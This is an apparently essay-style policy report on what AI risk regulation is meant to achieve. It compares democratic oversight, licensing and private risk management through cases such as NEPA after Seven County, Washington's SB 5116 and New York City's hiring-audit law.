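# What AI Risk Regulation Is For: Democratic Oversight, Licensing, or Better Private Risk Management

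## What risk regulation is, and three aims it can serve

AI risk regulation is law meant to identify and reduce the possible harms of artificial intelligence before they happen, usually while still allowing its use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example, and members of the US Congress and state legislatures have proposed others. The central tool in most of these laws is the impact assessment, a documented study of the harms a system may cause and the steps its makers or users take to reduce them.

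An impact assessment may be written for the public, for a regulator or only for the company itself. A bill that came before the Washington State legislature in 2021 and 2022 would have required state agencies to write an "algorithmic accountability report" on their automated decision systems, open the draft to public comment and get approval from the office of the state's chief information officer. The counterpart in the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act was a "conformity assessment", which the maker of a high-risk system had to complete before putting the system on the market. A regulator could later check the system against it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats impact assessment as part of a company's ordinary internal management, with no duty to show the result to anyone.

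Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, attributed these differences to differing purposes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Kaminski argued that lawmakers had borrowed the impact assessment from several older fields that had each used it for a different purpose, and that people arguing over AI bills often had different goals without saying so.

### Risk and harm

In 2014 Amazon built a program to search for job candidates and trained it on ten years of résumés. Most of the successful applicants in those years had been men. By 2015 the developers had noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and penalised graduates of all-women's colleges, and Amazon decided not to use it. When such a program rejects a woman, a harm has happened to a particular person, who may be able to sue. Before release, the program poses a risk, which is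 the prospect that it will wrongly reject some share of the women who apply, though nobody can say which ones.

On Kaminski's account, risk concerns possible future harm to populations rather than to particular people. Analysts usually try to quantify it. Lawyers tend to use the word when causes are tangled, as when biased data, a vendor's design and an employer's careless use all contribute to one job applicant's rejection. The word also implies choice, since people avoid dangers but take risks when they expect to gain something.

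Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability × severity

The word "risk" has other meanings besides this product. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished four uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability times its consequence. She illustrates the last with a language model that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

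Multiplying probability by harm gives one expected death a year both for a certain loss of one life a year and for a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing a million lives, yet few people would want the law to treat the two alike. This hardly matters for a hiring tool, because errors are frequent and an auditor with enough records can count them. It matters a great deal for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the feared event might be a cyberattack of a kind that has never happened, and there are no past records from which to calculate its probability.

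Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as putting severity first. They also found that neither the European Commission's original study of the Act's likely effects nor its later guidelines set out a method for calculating risk. They warn that if companies may pick the method themselves, some will engage in "risk hacking", measuring risk in whatever way puts their system in a lower category, where fewer duties apply.

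A further difficulty is that the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Even the hiring tool, the easier case, can't be tested for fairness until someone decides whether fairness means treating all applicants identically or making some allowance for unequal starting points, and lawyers have long disagreed about that. Kaminski doubted that developers could sensibly test for harm to dignity or autonomy against numerical thresholds, as the 2021 draft seemed to require. Gasiola and colleagues think risk assessment and the protection of rights can fit together. On their reading, the Act's drafters first weighed the possible harm to rights against the legitimate purpose of a system, and then weighed the reduction in risk from a given rule against the burden it puts on companies and regulators. Numerical estimates can inform this weighing, but the approach doesn't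 settle how much each consideration should count, and Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political.

### Liability, bans and precaution

Liability applies after an injury, between the injured person and whoever caused it. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Three years later, the company still had to face claims that its software had screened out applicants to other firms, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

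Kaminski collected the reasons scholars give for not relying on such suits. Rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked them. The program may behave in ways its programmers did not foresee, which makes fault hard to establish. Expert witnesses are expensive, and many of the harms are small and spread over thousands of people, none of whom has much reason to sue alone. It is also unclear whether to blame the firm that wrote the tool or the employer that used it. Risk regulation avoids this question by focusing on the system's design.

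This change of view can be large. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had apparently been looking at her phone. Safety investigators looked at the whole operation. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and switched off the car's built-in automatic braking. In tests by Volvo, the carmaker, that braking would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 cases. Kaminski thinks the account based on the whole operation is in many ways more accurate. She also thinks it has a drawback, because people who discuss crash rates tacitly accept that the cars will be on the road and that some people will die.

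Lawsuits can compensate people, force companies to make internal documents public, and influence regulatory standards over time, all of which risk regulation does badly by itself. The case for acting early on frontier models is still strong, because a court judgment cannot reverse a catastrophe.

A ban forbids a use. Precaution is a rule for dealing with uncertainty. When the possible harm is serious and the evidence is incomplete, the authorities restrict the technology first and relax the restriction once someone has shown that the technology is safe enough. In the United States, for example, the Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibited any amount of a food additive that research showed might cause cancer. A regulator who thinks in terms of risk in the narrow sense would want to know how much of the additive people eat, how many cancers it causes and what removing it would cost. Supporters of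 precaution mostly worry that laws will be too weak, while supporters of the narrower approach worry that they will be too strict.

This is still disputed for frontier models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks, because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. Others who share his view add that one must discount the threat by how unlikely it is. The article replies by distinguishing cost-benefit analysis, which can conclude that doing nothing is best, from cost-effectiveness analysis, which takes the goal as settled and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. For catastrophic risks, even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, asks only for cost-effectiveness. But this distinction doesn't determine whether a given threat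 is serious enough to justify treating the goal as settled.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) raises a different objection, to the risk approach as a whole. It argues that the approach presumes that people can list harms in advance, that causes stay stable enough to predict, and that regulation does not itself change how the system behaves. The first two assumptions are tolerable for a tool that ranks job applicants, but much less safe for a model that millions of people put to uses its makers never considered. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Jennifer Wang and Solon Barocas (2025) similarly argue that policymakers designed many of their regulatory tools for predictive AI, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative AI. Taken seriously, these objections favour monitoring a system after release over trusting a study made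 beforehand, though they do not show that such studies are worthless.

Kaminski does not treat these approaches as strictly separate. In a shorter paper of the same year, *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), she argued that well-designed risk regulation should contain elements of both precaution and liability. She sorted the available tools into precautionary ones, such as bans and licences, tools for assessing and reducing risks, and measures that apply once a product is in use, such as monitoring and recalls. She complained that most AI laws used the second group and neglected the other two.

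### Four models and three aims

Kaminski found at least four models of risk regulation behind the AI laws she studied.

Quantitative cost-benefit analysis developed in US administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials measure a harm, put a value on it and compare it with the cost of a rule. The precision of these figures can mislead. When American regulators had to decide what animal studies of carcinogens implied for people, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, which was a policy judgement. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this a "science charade", because it hides a political choice from voters by presenting it as a technical one. In defence of the method, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that even rough estimates help people compare scenarios and show at which step of a scenario AI adds most to the danger, but concedes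 that such estimates are only as good as their assumptions.

Democratic oversight comes from environmental law, where an agency publishes an environmental impact statement so that the public can debate a project before it begins. In a third model, which spread from the British government's Hampton Report of 2005, a central regulator scores firms or activities by risk and sends inspectors to those with the highest scores. The last model is enterprise risk management, a company's continuing internal process for finding, ranking and reducing risks. NIST's framework is an example. Kaminski did not mean the list to be complete. She left out the highly centralised control of nuclear reactors, for instance, because she saw nothing like it in the AI proposals.

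She traced the impact assessment to three sources: the environmental impact statement, central licensing, and companies' management of their own risks. She then asked what policymakers want from risk regulation in general. They might want to give the public a say in, and oversight of, risks that affect the whole society; to create something like a licensing system, with permits, monitoring and central control; or to copy and strengthen what companies already do to reduce risk. She left open that they might want some of each.

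The four models give only three aims because one of them, cost-benefit analysis, is mainly a method of deciding how much risk is worth accepting. Licensing agencies and company risk committees can both use it. Citizens at a public hearing can argue from it too, though Kaminski warns that a strictly quantitative study may miss the values they care about.

This report groups the allocation of effort by risk with licensing, because Kaminski treats the assessments in the EU's laws as a "watered-down version of centralized licensing" in which the company examines its own system in place of the agency, and the agency concentrates on the systems that look most dangerous. The two are only partly alike, since true licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, while risk allocation leaves most activities lawful from the start and the regulator has to find a reason to examine them. But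 both give a central regulator the power to judge, which separates them from the other aims.

For the hiring tool, the first aim would lead to a published study that job applicants could comment on before any employer used the tool. Under a licensing law, the vendor would submit the study to an agency that could refuse permission. Under a lighter version, the vendor would certify its own tool and keep the documentation ready for inspection. Under the third aim, the vendor would run its tests every time it changed the software, and might never show them to an outsider. The same choices arise for a frontier model, but a public study might describe how to misuse the model.

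### The assumption that people should use the technology

Kaminski thought that most of these laws, whatever their aim, share a premise she called "techno-correctionism", a term she borrowed from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. It means treating a technology's faults as defects to repair so that people can use it, while neglecting whether they should use it at all. Facial recognition is one of her examples. Early systems were notably bad at recognising Black women, and a law can require better accuracy. But a perfectly accurate system would still let the police follow everyone through every public square, and whether to allow that is a political decision. She also wrote in *The Developing Law of AI* that hiring programs that supposedly read an applicant's personality or "affect" have no scientific basis, and that regulators should ban such "snake oil" where it has significant effects on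 people.

One reply is that a risk regime can contain bans, as the AI Act does. Gasiola and colleagues treat the Act's prohibitions as an ordinary strategy of risk management. The Act avoids unacceptable risks by prohibiting them, reduces high risks through mandatory requirements and accepts minimal risks. For example, it bans emotion recognition systems in the workplace, which are similar to the hiring programs that Kaminski wanted to ban. It does so because of their effects on workers' rights, but allows them for medical or safety reasons.

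The reply is correct but limited, and Kaminski had anticipated part of it. She noted the bans in the EU draft and the Washington bill, and called the EU's an exception. She still worried that such bans are narrow. The draft restricted police use of real-time facial recognition in public places but not closely related uses by private companies. The workplace rule also shows that a ban within a risk regime still depends on weighing harms against benefits, so a good enough purpose can justify an exception. The Act's method does not reflect the belief that a use can be wrong whatever its benefits, even where the Act forbids that use.

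Private risk management can also lead a company to reject an AI system. Amazon dropped its recruitment program after its own staff found that it was biased against women. But Amazon made that decision alone, without involving the women the program would have marked down.

### Questions to put to each aim

Kaminski first posted her article in August 2022. Apart from the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, and NIST's voluntary framework, finished in January 2023, she was working from bills and drafts. The EU has since enacted its AI Act. She described the article as "diagnostic" rather than "prescriptive", so she set out the possible aims without ranking them. Choosing among them requires judging each by the same tests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* compares existing frameworks by what they protect, whom they put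 in charge, which tools they prescribe and at what point in a system they intervene. Four slightly different questions are more useful for comparing aims.

Risk regulation raises the question of who decides what risk is acceptable. Every hiring tool makes errors, for example, so someone has to decide how many wrongful rejections are tolerable, and by which measure of fairness. The EU draft left much of that decision to private standards bodies and the companies themselves. It could instead be made by a legislature, by an agency or in a public hearing.

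*Who sees the evidence?* Applicants cannot object to a tool that failed its tests if they never learn of the failure, and an agency that receives only a summary has to trust the company about the rest. But companies say that disclosure exposes their secrets and discourages candid testing.

*When does the check happen?* A study before release happens when the system is easiest to stop but least understood. The hiring tool may behave differently on a new group of applicants, and people may not discover what a frontier model can do until months after its release.

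If an assessment finds a serious fault, the result may be a public debate, the loss of the company's permit, or a memo that its managers are free to ignore.

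## Public input and accountability

Democratic oversight has two parts, public input and accountability. Public input lets people outside the company and the regulator influence a decision before it is made. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Campaigners often ask for both by calling for transparency, but a company can be transparent without providing either.

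### Publishing everything and changing nothing

The vendor of a hiring tool could publish its test results, its training data and its staff's doubts about the product. It could also invite comments and post them all on its website, then keep selling the same tool.

The vendor has provided disclosure, which gives outsiders information but helps only those who can act on it. An applicant who learns that the tool marks down women can decide not to apply, but then she loses the chance of a job while the vendor loses nothing. The safety frameworks that some US states now require frontier developers to publish are similarly limited unless someone can act on what they contain.

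It is less clear whether the vendor has consulted anyone. Consultation means asking outsiders for their views before deciding, so it was only a formality if the vendor had already made up its mind. The law sometimes accepts this kind of formality. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that assesses a risky use of personal data must consult the people affected "where appropriate". Kaminski points out that the official guidelines accept a survey as consultation, and that a company can skip even this if it writes down its reasons.

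Participation here means that outsiders have some power over the outcome, such as a vote or a veto. The vendor's commenters had no such power. Although the vendor explained itself at length, it did not answer to a forum, meaning a court, agency or committee that can question it, judge its answers and penalise it. Its customers could leave, but they are the employers who use the tool, not the people it rejects.

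Finally, a right to contest lets an individual challenge a decision after it is made. A rejected applicant has this right if she can require someone with the power to reverse the result to review her case. The right may help her even if nobody consulted her about the tool. Without it, she may gain nothing from a public hearing, even one that went well.

The vendor could have refused to change the tool and still been accountable if a court with the power to ban the tool had examined it and found it fair. By the same reasoning, an attendance figure is little evidence of public influence. Showing influence requires showing that the decision could have gone differently because of what outsiders said.

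### The environmental impact statement

Most proposals for democratic oversight of AI borrow from the environmental impact statement, which Congress created in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969. The Act binds federal agencies and covers their own projects as well as the permits and money they give to others. It applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Few of these actions get a full statement, which normally runs to 150 to 300 pages and takes up to two years. Agencies must write one when they can foresee a significant effect on the environment. When they do not know whether the effects will be significant, they write an assessment of up to 75 pages, and they exempt whole categories of routine action from both.

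A planned oil railway in Utah illustrates the procedure. In May 2020 a group of counties called the Seven County Infrastructure Coalition applied to the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that authorises new railway lines, to build about 85 miles of track. The line would carry waxy crude oil from the Uinta Basin towards refineries elsewhere in the country.

An agency in the Board's position first announces that it will prepare a statement and asks the public what to study. It then drafts the statement, describing the project's foreseeable effects, any irreversible use of resources, and reasonable alternatives to the project. Under the rules of the time, the agency had to publish the draft for public comment. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups commented that the Board had neglected the extra oil drilling, the added oil-train traffic, and the refining near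 Gulf Coast communities that already suffered from pollution.

The agency then had to respond to the comments in a final statement. It could modify the proposal, develop another alternative, or explain why a comment called for no change. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* notes that agencies "are not required to change an EIS to address a comment". The Board approved the railway without studying the drilling and refining in detail, and set conditions meant to reduce the environmental damage.

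Opponents can then go to court. NEPA gives them no general right to sue, so they rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In NEPA cases, judges have traditionally asked whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences.

Lawyers call NEPA procedural because it governs how agencies decide and leaves the decision to them. The Supreme Court said that it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may find that a project will ruin a wetland and approve it anyway, as long as it has studied the wetland and no other law forbids the project. Kaminski also calls the process static, because the study comes before the project and nobody has a continuing duty to check compliance afterwards. The old rules did require a supplement if the agency substantially changed its plans or learned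 something significant. A one-off study works fairly well for a railway, whose route is fixed once it is built, but badly for software such as a hiring tool, which a vendor can retrain the week after the hearing.

Formally, then, a federal agency can act much like the vendor that publishes everything and changes nothing. In practice, lawsuits gave commenters some leverage. Plaintiffs frequently argued that an agency had not properly considered comments or other relevant information, and a court that agreed would ordinarily cancel the approval. An official who ignored a well-founded objection therefore risked losing the project. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* reports that agencies learned something about a project's design or an alternative to it, and that this affected their decisions in many instances, but it does not say how many.

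### What Seven County changed

In August 2023 a federal appeals court sided with Eagle County and cancelled parts of the statement and the approval. The Board could refuse the railway if environmental harm outweighed the benefits to transport, and nobody disputed that the line was meant to expand oil production. The court concluded that the Board had to consider the effects of that production, even if it could not control them directly.

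On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed this ruling. All eight participating justices agreed that the railway could go ahead but disagreed about why. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) sets out the two positions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail, if their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project at hand and leave out projects separate in time or place, even foreseeable ones.

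Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for three justices, would have decided the case on a narrower ground. A railway has to carry whatever lawful freight its customers bring, so the Board could not have refused the line over the oil and had no duty to study the oil's effects. Her approach makes an agency's duty to study a harm depend on its power to prevent it, while the majority's lets an agency leave out harms it might have been able to prevent if it can reasonably explain why they belong to another project.

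The Court also weakened the penalty for a defective statement, which no longer necessarily causes a project to lose its approval. The main question is whether the agency knew enough to make an informed decision.

Lower courts have followed this lead. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by a law firm that advises developers, reviewed 44 decisions that applied the ruling and found that agencies had won more than 80% of them. In some cases the agency had never explained where it drew the line, so the court worked out a line itself and then deferred to it. By March 2026 only three rulings had cancelled an agency's action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). Agencies have always won many of these cases, so the 80% figure is hard to interpret without the rate for earlier years. The Supreme Court itself had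 never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge, as the Cato Institute article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* observes, so the change is mainly in what lower courts feel free to do.

Courts apparently still protect the public's chance to comment. WilmerHale describes a case in which a federal court in Washington State threw out a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for anyone to comment on meaningfully. But courts have become much less willing to ask whether an agency gave a comment its proper weight.

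The executive branch has also narrowed the public's chance to comment on environmental reviews. In April 2025, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the rules it had maintained for nearly fifty years on how all agencies should apply the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Several departments issued replacements that July. One change, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, is that agencies no longer have to publish a draft environmental impact statement. The Act still requires an agency to invite comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement. The public can therefore suggest what the agency should study, but may not see its findings until the decision is final.

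Lawmakers who want to copy this model for AI should note that little of its force came from the text of the Act. Judges and the White House council supplied much of it, and other judges and officials later took much of it away over a few months. The basic duty to write a statement stayed in place.

### Washington's bill on government algorithms

In January 2021 four Washington State senators introduced SB 5116, which would have required public agencies to write algorithmic accountability reports. For example, a welfare office that used software to flag claims for refusal would have had to report details including the source of the data, whether an independent party had tested the system for bias, its likely effects on civil liberties and marginalised groups, its cost, and any free products the vendor had offered (Washington State Legislature, 2021).

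The director of the state's Office of the Chief Information Officer would have posted the report online and taken public comments for at least 30 days. The director would then have approved the system, refused it, or changed the rules for its use.

These provisions follow NEPA but add a veto. The bill also set standards that every system had to meet, whatever its report contained. Agencies could not use a system that discriminated, let software alone make a final decision about anyone's legal rights, or use AI to profile people in public places. Anyone affected by a system would have received a plain notice about it and an explanation they could understand, and could have appealed to a person, who would have had to decide within 20 days. People injured by a violation could have asked a court to restore a lost benefit or enforce the law.

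The bill also would have required more ongoing oversight than an impact statement does. The chief information officer would have audited the agencies every year to check whether they followed their approved reports, and each agency would have published how many people had asked for human review and the results.

SB 5116 provided for disclosure, consultation, answerability and a right to contest, but it did not give the public power over the outcome. When writing the detailed rules, the director had to consult representatives of the communities that such systems affect most, but they could only advise. The director had to explain each decision in writing, but did not have to reply to individual comments or mention objections in the explanation.

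The bill had practical weaknesses. It made one office read a report on every system in use, regardless of risk. Agencies with existing systems had until January 1, 2022 to comply or switch them off. The Association of Washington Cities (2022) opposed the bill because it would take staff time, require reports that the state offered no money to pay for, and increase exposure to lawsuits. It also complained that a state agency would write rules for local governments without asking them, which is an argument for consultation.

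By 2022 the sponsors had a softer version of the bill. The chief information officer would adopt guidelines and decide which systems to examine first, while a new review board would read the reports and audit a selection, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report* (2022). A Senate committee scheduled a vote for February 7, 2022 but took no action, according to BillTrack50. SB 5116 remains the clearest design for democratic oversight of AI in the United States, but because it never became law, nobody knows how many people would have commented or how often the director would have taken their comments into account.

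### The case for giving the public a say

Advocates of democratic oversight argue that how much risk to accept is partly a value judgement. Experts can present value judgements as technical findings, so a law that leaves the decision to experts may hide a political choice. On this view, the law should give people who bear a risk a say in such choices.

Hiring offers a simple illustration of the value judgement. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that an employer's records suggest that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects those 100 people and nobody else makes no errors by that measure. But it selects women at a lower rate than men. Auditors express the difference as an impact ratio:

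impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Here the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York City, explains that under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, the vendor could let through eight women who are unqualified according to the records, or turn away ten men who are qualified according to them. It could instead decide that the records are biased and look for another measure of merit. A statistician can work out the consequences of each option, but statistics can't determine which is right.

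Critics reply that people without training will get such matters wrong, because they may fear a rare, dramatic accident more than a common, dull one and cannot judge whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. This is a good reason to let specialists estimate the risk, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk others should tolerate. The two jobs are easy to separate for a hiring tool, because an auditor can show a table of error rates to a public meeting. They are harder to separate for a frontier model. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten and another at one in a million, the decision depends mostly on which expert to believe, and the public is poorly placed to judge that.

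The claim about experts repeats Wagner's "science charade" argument. Wagner wrote about toxic substances. Toxicologists cannot ethically test large doses on people, and no practicable study is large enough to detect a very small effect at low doses, so someone has to decide how cautious to be. If an official announces the resulting limit as a scientific finding, anyone who objects appears to be disputing the science.

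One alternative to public participation is for an agency to admit which of its assumptions are policy choices and for a court to check that it has. Seven County suggests that this would not help outsiders much. Kavanaugh's opinion described an agency's choices about an impact statement as "policy-laden" and gave that as a reason for courts to leave them alone. An agency can therefore call its choices policy and still be the only one that makes them. To address Wagner's worry, a regime has to let someone outside the agency contest those choices.

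It is hard to say who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In a democracy, elected legislatures already make that decision, and most adults can vote for their members. People who attend a public hearing are not elected, so if they could overrule a law, a small organised group could defeat the majority.

The usual reply is that legislatures leave the hard part, deciding what a law's broad terms mean, to others. The GDPR, for example, protects "fairness" and "fundamental rights" without defining them closely, and Kaminski warns that companies may interpret them to suit themselves. On this view, since someone other than the legislature will decide, the affected public has a better claim to do so than the company. That seems right, but it only supports a public role in applying a law within limits the legislature has set, and not a public veto over the law itself.

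Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) go further in *The Last Vote*, proposing that public participation should grow with risk. Low-risk uses of AI would get comment periods and hearings, medium-risk uses would get citizen panels and workshops, and high-risk uses would need the agreement of stakeholder groups with formal vetoes. They acknowledge that the deliberation may cost more than institutions can afford, that powerful companies may resist, and that they have no clear method for identifying who legitimately represents a community. The last problem is especially serious for their scheme because a person who represents nobody can do much more harm with a veto than as an adviser.

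Consultation can also overburden the communities most likely to suffer from AI systems, as Kaminski notes. A company can send paid staff to meetings, whereas a cleaner rejected by a hiring tool has to take an evening off. Governments can reduce this burden by paying participants and by consulting them once about a whole class of systems instead of about every product.

Public input can also cause delays. The Cato article criticizes lower courts for turning NEPA's procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating major infrastructure projects. Spending two years on an impact statement would be absurd for a frontier model, which its developer may replace several times in that period. But SB 5116 required only 30 days of comment, and most federal actions do not need a full study under NEPA. The public could also settle the standards in advance and let a regulator apply them, so that a new release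 would not need a hearing. This would save time, but the standards would have to be more general because people would be commenting on systems that did not yet exist.

I think a modest version of the argument survives these objections. It justifies giving affected people a real opportunity to influence how officials apply a law and requiring someone to answer them, but not asking the public to estimate technical risks or letting whoever attends a meeting make the final decision. Another objection is that companies assess themselves less honestly when they know the public will read the result. That objection concerns the conflict between this aim and private risk management.

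### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is a form of oversight that relies almost entirely on disclosure. It applies to software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate the software's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

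The law sets no minimum ratio. It would let an employer whose tool scored 0.5 publish the figure and keep using the tool, though the employer might be sued under other laws. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers and vendors would respond by making the tools fairer.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers looked up 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3%).

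The study could not establish that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of this. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other had decided that the score was just one consideration among several. Some employers may also have used no such software, or sent their notices by email. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it.

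Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that hiring software in New York is fairly unbiased, but it could equally mean that employers with bad results did not publish them. Publishing a low ratio would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year.

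The public could do little to enforce the law either. Applicants cannot sue under it, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, though an applicant who sees no notice cannot tell that one was required. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence that applicants were content. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at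 least 17 possible violations in the same 32. The auditors also reported that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Together, the study and the audit are strong evidence that this law gave job applicants little influence. The student survey covered only the early months, when some employers were still looking for auditors, but the Comptroller's audit covered two years and found the system working no better. They are weaker evidence against democratic oversight in general, because Local Law 144 gave applicants no say in what level of bias was acceptable, gave them no forum, and let employers decide whether it applied. A fair test of democratic oversight would need a law with more of SB 5116's provisions.

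The Comptroller's audit provided accountability without requiring the public to attend anything, and it had some effect. An outside body questioned the department, assessed its answers and published its findings. The department agreed to most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

### Who takes part

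Before New York City's rules on automated hiring tools took effect, the city held two rounds of public comment. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's collection of comments, includes one asking the city to delete "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition of a hiring tool and to give more examples of software that the rules would not cover. NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system, also submitted comments. Organisations with lawyers understand that the rest of the rules depend on this definition. An ordinary applicant is more likely to write about an unfair rejection and may never mention the definition, even though it will determine whether the law protects her.

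A much larger consultation shows a similar division of labour. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to make AI companies accountable. In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue, an AI company that had itself commented, sorted about 1,450 of the replies.

| Who commented | Number of comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
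| Individuals | 1,262 | 87% |
| Non-profits | 76 | 5% |
| Corporations | 52 | 4% |
| Industry groups | 31 | 2% |
| Academic groups | 27 | 2% |

Individuals dominated the consultation by number of participants. Most wrote about harms they feared, such as losing their livelihoods, discrimination, deepfakes and the misuse of their data, though many also suggested policies. Corporations and industry groups generally wanted to regulate themselves or keep any rules narrow, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Twenty corporations used the phrase "risk-based" about regulation. Imbue was the only one of them to oppose the idea, because it thinks liability restrains companies better than audits do. Its account of its competitors' motives is therefore not neutral, and is less reliable than the counts.

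These numbers cannot show who influenced the agency. That would require comparing what officials intended before the consultation with what they recommended afterwards, and tracing the differences to particular comments. There is some reason to expect a few detailed comments to have more influence than many general ones. An official drafting a rule can copy a definition from a trade association's letter, but from a thousand letters about lost jobs she learns only that people are worried, and she still has to work out the wording herself.

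The problem is sharper in European standard-setting. Kaminski objected that the draft AI Act's reliance on private standards bodies puts "big, complex, and contested policy decisions in the hands of private entities". A standard for testing a hiring tool might specify which measure of fairness to use, and so decide between the eight women and the ten men. Taking part in that work requires technical knowledge and much time, which a large company can supply more easily than a trade union or a civil rights group. Who takes part also matters more than it does when people write to a government agency, because members of the committee that writes the standard help decide what it says.

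Good surveys and deliberative polls select people at random, so they include people who would never read a government notice or respond to a consultation. The weakness of a survey is that many respondents will be giving an opinion about AI rules for the first time. In a deliberative poll, the organisers also give participants briefing papers, let them question experts and talk among themselves, and ask for their opinions before and after. This answers part of the objection about expertise and most of the objection about unrepresentative participants. Organisers could reasonably use a deliberative poll to put the choice about impact ratios to a few hundred people and report what they thought once they understood it.

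But a poll has only as much power as the officials who commission it choose to give it. A legislature could require a regulator to hold one before setting a standard and to publish its reasons if it departs from the result. Without such a duty, politicians can quote polls that agree with them and ignore the rest. They can disregard strong support at a public hearing just as easily. After SB 5116 failed, its sponsor, Senator Bob Hasegawa, tried again with SB 5356. The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state*, a post by a supporter of such laws, reports that the testimony and sign-in sheets at the bill's hearing were overwhelmingly favourable. The committee let the deadline pass without acting on the bill.

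## Licensing: permission before release and monitoring after it

The people who put their names on the sign-in sheets for Washington's SB 5356 could only ask a committee to act. Under licensing, a company that has finished a frontier model cannot release it until an agency approves, and the agency can refuse.

### The parts of a licence

A complete licence has seven parts. It begins with a default prohibition, so nobody may carry out the activity without permission. The law sets a standard, and the applicant must provide evidence of meeting it. A decision-maker, usually an agency, grants or refuses permission and can attach conditions, such as a limit on who may use the product. The agency then monitors the product in use and can withdraw permission if the product proves more dangerous than the evidence suggested.

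People often confuse licensing with other arrangements that bring a company into contact with an agency before release. One is registration, which requires a company to give an agency its name and some facts about its products but then lets it sell them at once. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, relies largely on duties of this kind. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it, and could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", although it also contains an emergency power.

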